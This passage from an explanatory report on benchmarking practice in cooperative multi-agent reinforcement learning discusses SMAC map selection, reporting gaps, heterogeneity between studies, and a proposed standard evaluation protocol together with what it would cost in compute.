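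QMIX and its variants were tested most often on 2s3z (18 papers), 3s_vs_5z and 3s5z (14 each). The survey's counts don't show whether a map poses the difficulty that researchers attribute to it, which has to be tested by experiment. Ellis and colleagues, for example, found that agents did just as well on 2s3z and 3s5z without observations. The survey also recorded the map and game version but not the reward, which can determine whether an algorithm wins at all.

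### What the papers report

Many of the papers left out details that readers need to interpret a score.

| Practice | Papers, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| States how it combined results across training runs | 54 |
| States the number of training runs | 53 |
| Gives a measure of spread | 49 |
| Provides public code | 36 |
| Removes parts of the method to see which ones matter | 33 |
| States the number of episodes per test | 26 |
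| States how often it tested the agents during training | 20 |
| Combines results across maps or environments | 8 |
| Uses a statistical test | 1 |

Researchers most commonly used five training runs in SMAC. They had often used 10 to 20 in an earlier StarCraft environment, and Gorsane and colleagues suggest the number fell because SMAC needs more computation.

With so few runs, the choice between median and mean can change a result substantially. Suppose an algorithm wins 90% of its battles in three runs and none in the other two. Its median win rate is 90%, but its mean is 54%. "The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge" recommended the median, which became common in papers on SMAC, while papers on MPE mostly used the mean.

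The papers also used 25 metrics, which Gorsane and colleagues reduced to 12 by merging names for the same metric. Half of the papers reported win rates and about a third reported returns. A team can increase its return without winning more often, because SMAC's dense reward also counts damage dealt in battles that the team loses.

Papers reported widely different scores for the same algorithm on the same map. For QMIX on MMM2, differences in game version and training time explained part of the variation. But scores still differed between papers that matched on every reported detail, including these two, so unreported details probably mattered too.

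### How the choice of maps can reverse a ranking

The SMAC returns that Papoudakis and colleagues published show how much a ranking can depend on the selection.

| Map | MAA2C | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 20.20 | 16.72 |
| 3s5z | 19.95 | 16.44 |
| corridor | 8.97 | 15.72 |
| MMM2 | 10.37 | 13.69 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 6.68 | 21.15 |
| Average of all five | 13.2 | 16.7 |

Two papers could report accurate results and still reach opposite conclusions about whether a centralised critic helps, because they tested different maps. A paper that tested only 2s_vs_1sc and 3s5z would report an average of 20.1 for MAA2C and 16.6 for IQL, and could conclude that it does. With only corridor and 3s_vs_5z, the averages would be 7.8 for MAA2C and 18.4 for IQL. Of the ten possible pairs of maps, IQL is ahead on seven and MAA2C on three, but MAA2C's lead is less than 0.1 on two of those three.

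The results across all five maps also do not settle whether IQL or MAA2C is better. IQL leads mainly because of 3s_vs_5z. Without that map, IQL would average 15.6 and MAA2C 14.9. Papoudakis and colleagues also tuned both algorithms on 3s5z, which may have favoured whichever algorithm benefits more from settings suited to that map.

Gorsane and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with the original SMAC data, which cover four algorithms on 14 maps with five runs each. Over all 14 maps, QMIX performed better than VDN and learned faster. They then kept only six maps, a typical number for a paper, chosen to include a mix of difficulties. On these six, QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

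There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so an author who chooses after seeing the results has many sets to search for a favourable one. The reanalysis shows that map selection can change a conclusion, but not that authors have selected maps to get a favourable result. They may have lacked the computing time to run more.

Easy maps can also make algorithms look more alike than they are. On 3s_vs_5z, MAPPO's return is 11.5 points higher than MAA2C's. On 2s_vs_1sc, both score about 20.2, as do IA2C and IPPO. Averaged over the two maps, MAPPO's lead over MAA2C is 5.8 points. With four maps like 2s_vs_1sc for every one like 3s_vs_5z, the average lead would be 2.3.

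Rescaling scores can instead exaggerate small differences. If a paper compared only these four algorithms on 2s_vs_1sc and gave the worst a 0 and the best a 1, MAA2C would get 0 and MAPPO 1, although their original scores differ by only 0.05 points.

### Have researchers solved SMAC?

By 2021, the best published win rates were close to 100% on most of the 14 most popular SMAC maps and around 80–90% on the rest. Gorsane and colleagues took this as a possible sign that the field had overfitted, meaning researchers had developed methods that suit these maps but may not work well elsewhere. However, the best published result also tends to rise when more people try, even if the typical result stays the same.

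In *How much can change in a year?*, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) extended the survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022. They concluded that all SMAC scenarios outside the "super hard" category had become trivial to solve, and found that researchers were using fewer of the easy ones. SMAC and MPE remained the most popular environments, and LBF and RWARE were still little used.

Independent learners had become rarer as baselines, so papers less often included a comparison that researchers rely on to look for effects of non-stationarity. COMA had disappeared from the new papers, and MAPPO appeared in only 16% of them.

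Reporting had hardly improved. A fifth of the new papers did not explain how they combined results. Singh and colleagues also say the share of papers showing a measure of spread went from 33.8% to 31%. These figures are probably the share showing none, since 26 of the original 75 papers (35%) gave no such measure.

A later analysis casts doubt on whether the easier maps are trivial. *Quantifying Statistical Heterogeneity and Reproducibility in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Liu, 2025) combined SMAC results from 22 studies, selected from 324, and compared win rates after two million timesteps for five older algorithms on each of five maps. On 1c3s5z, an easy map, QMIX won 88% of battles on average, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the average win rate of a new study should fall, extended below 50%. On 5m_vs_6m, which is not in the "super hard" category,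 QMIX averaged only 55%.

These results don't contradict near-perfect scores elsewhere, because Li and Liu looked at standard baselines with a fixed training budget, not the best methods with the best settings.

To measure disagreement between studies, Li and Liu used

I² = τ² / (τ² + v),

where τ² is the variance between studies and v is the average variance within a study. If studies typically differ by 10 percentage points and runs within a study by 5, I² is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 80%. It was at least that high in 17 of the 25 combinations.

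At least three of these 17 are misleading because the algorithm almost never won. IQL, for example, had an average win rate below 1% on MMM2 but an I² of 93%. When nearly all runs score zero, v is tiny, so even a small difference between studies produces a high I². For the other combinations, I² may be too low, because Li and Liu used the variance of individual runs for v, and an average over several runs varies less than a single run.

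Li and Liu found that the year of publication explained some of the disagreement, but the StarCraft version and the completeness of the reporting did not. This seems to conflict with Gorsane and colleagues' finding that the game version explained part of the variation on MMM2. However, Li and Liu had only 22 studies, some of which did not state a version.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

No survey appears to count which scenarios cooperative MARL papers tested in 2025 and 2026. Li and Liu's analysis ends with studies from 2024 and covers only older baselines. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits reported results in detail, but only for one cyber-defence benchmark.

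Individual papers give some idea of current practice, although they are too few to represent the field:

- *MAGIC* (2026) uses MPE, SMAC and SMACv2, with five seeds and equal training budgets within each group of tests.
- *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses six of SMAC's harder maps, some football scenarios and a set of battles that require communication, also with five seeds.
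- *MARPO* (2025) uses football, the original SMAC and a selection of scenarios from SMAC-HARD, chosen to cover a range of difficulty.

Researchers in these examples still rely heavily on StarCraft but have added newer versions of it. The second paper's six SMAC maps include all four on which agents failed to learn without observations, so its results are more relevant to partial observability than results on 2s3z or 3s5z would be.

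The number of maps per paper still varies. Jin and colleagues used nearly 20 maps and counted between four and 11 in each of six earlier papers. They also wrote that their SMAC map names refer to SMACv2 variants of those scenarios, so two papers that list the same map name may report results from different tests.

Papers also differ in how they summarise training. *MAGIC* reports the final win rate, *MARPO* the average over the last two million timesteps, and Papoudakis and colleagues the best point during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that, on a set of Atari games, switching from final to maximum scores could change results by more than the real difference between two algorithms.

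### A standard protocol

Gorsane and colleagues proposed a protocol to make results easier to compare. Its main steps are:

1. The designers of an environment name a minimum set of scenarios that every paper must use. Li and Liu suggest that authors also register their list of maps before they run any experiments.
2. Researchers test in more than one environment and include the best published competitor.
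3. They tune every algorithm with the same computing budget.
4. They train each algorithm ten times per scenario and test it every 10,000 timesteps for 32 episodes. At the end, they test the best policy again for 320 episodes.
5. They rescale the scores on each scenario to between 0 and 1, and summarise them with an interquartile mean and a bootstrap interval.
6. They publish all settings, code and raw results.

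The extra test in step 4 corrects for luck. Suppose a policy wins half its battles and does not change during training. If it is tested 200 times over two million timesteps, with 32 episodes per test, the best test would show a win rate of about 74% by chance. A fresh test of 320 episodes would probably give a result within six percentage points of 50%.

The interquartile mean in step 5 is the average of the middle half of the scores. With ten runs on each of four maps, a researcher sorts the 40 scores, drops the ten lowest and ten highest, and averages the remaining 20, so a few extreme runs have little influence.

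To get a bootstrap interval, the researcher draws ten runs at random from the ten on each map, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Agarwal and colleagues tested this approach by training algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and drawing smaller samples of those runs. The interquartile mean gave much narrower intervals than the median, which needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. But with only three runs, the bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

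The interquartile mean can hide an algorithm's failure on a particular difficulty. If an algorithm does well on three of the four maps and scores zero in every run on the fourth, the calculation drops all ten zeros. An algorithm that did moderately well on the fourth map could get the same interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each possible score and would reveal the failures. A table of scores for each map would also show where they occurred.

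Even ten runs may not be enough to compare two algorithms. Gorsane and colleagues tried their protocol on one scenario in Flatland, a train-routing simulator. QMIX had an interquartile mean of 0.59, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.95, and IQL had 0.31, with an interval from 0 to 0.80. They concluded that they could not say much about which was better.

### What the protocol costs

Papoudakis and colleagues used 138,916 CPU hours for their experiments, excluding tuning, or about 16 years on a single processor core. They ran five seeds, and running ten would roughly double the computing time.

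Each extra seed also helps less than the one before. In *CRAX* (2026), a single-agent benchmark, the average width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. Researchers could therefore save computing time by running more seeds only on tasks where results vary a lot, but they would need to set the stopping rule in advance so that they don't stop when the results happen to look favorable.

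Fair tuning can require more training runs than the final experiments. Testing 24 combinations of settings with three seeds each on one map takes 72 runs per algorithm, while ten final runs on each of five maps take 50. Tuning separately on all five maps would take 360.

Skipping tuning is risky, though, because Li et al. (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that tuning alone substantially improved cooperation for every basic algorithm they tested.

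To limit computation, Gorsane and colleagues recommend training for two million timesteps by default, or 20 million for algorithms without a replay buffer. This repeats the unequal training lengths of the 2020 comparison and gives algorithms without a replay buffer the same advantage when rewards are sparse.

### The case against a fixed set

A fixed set of scenarios prevents authors from picking favourable ones, but the field can still overfit to that set over the years, even if every paper follows the rules, because researchers keep the ideas and settings that raise scores on it. This may already have happened with SMAC's popular maps.

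Gorsane and colleagues favour a 2011 proposal by Whiteson and colleagues that researchers tune their algorithms on one sample of environments and test them on another. Randomly generated scenarios make this possible, but they can make results less precise and progress harder to track. Gorsane and colleagues therefore accept that a fixed set of scenarios may be better for studying one specific improvement.

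Another problem, according to Singh and colleagues, is that designers who choose the set by hand bring in their own biases and may not know which scenarios are informative until researchers have overfitted to them. They suggest using methods that identify which skills each scenario requires. The open-loop experiments already offer a basis for choosing SMAC maps that test partial observability. Such a set could include 5m_vs_6m, where agents without observations failed, and leave out 2s3z, the map researchers used most often for QMIX.
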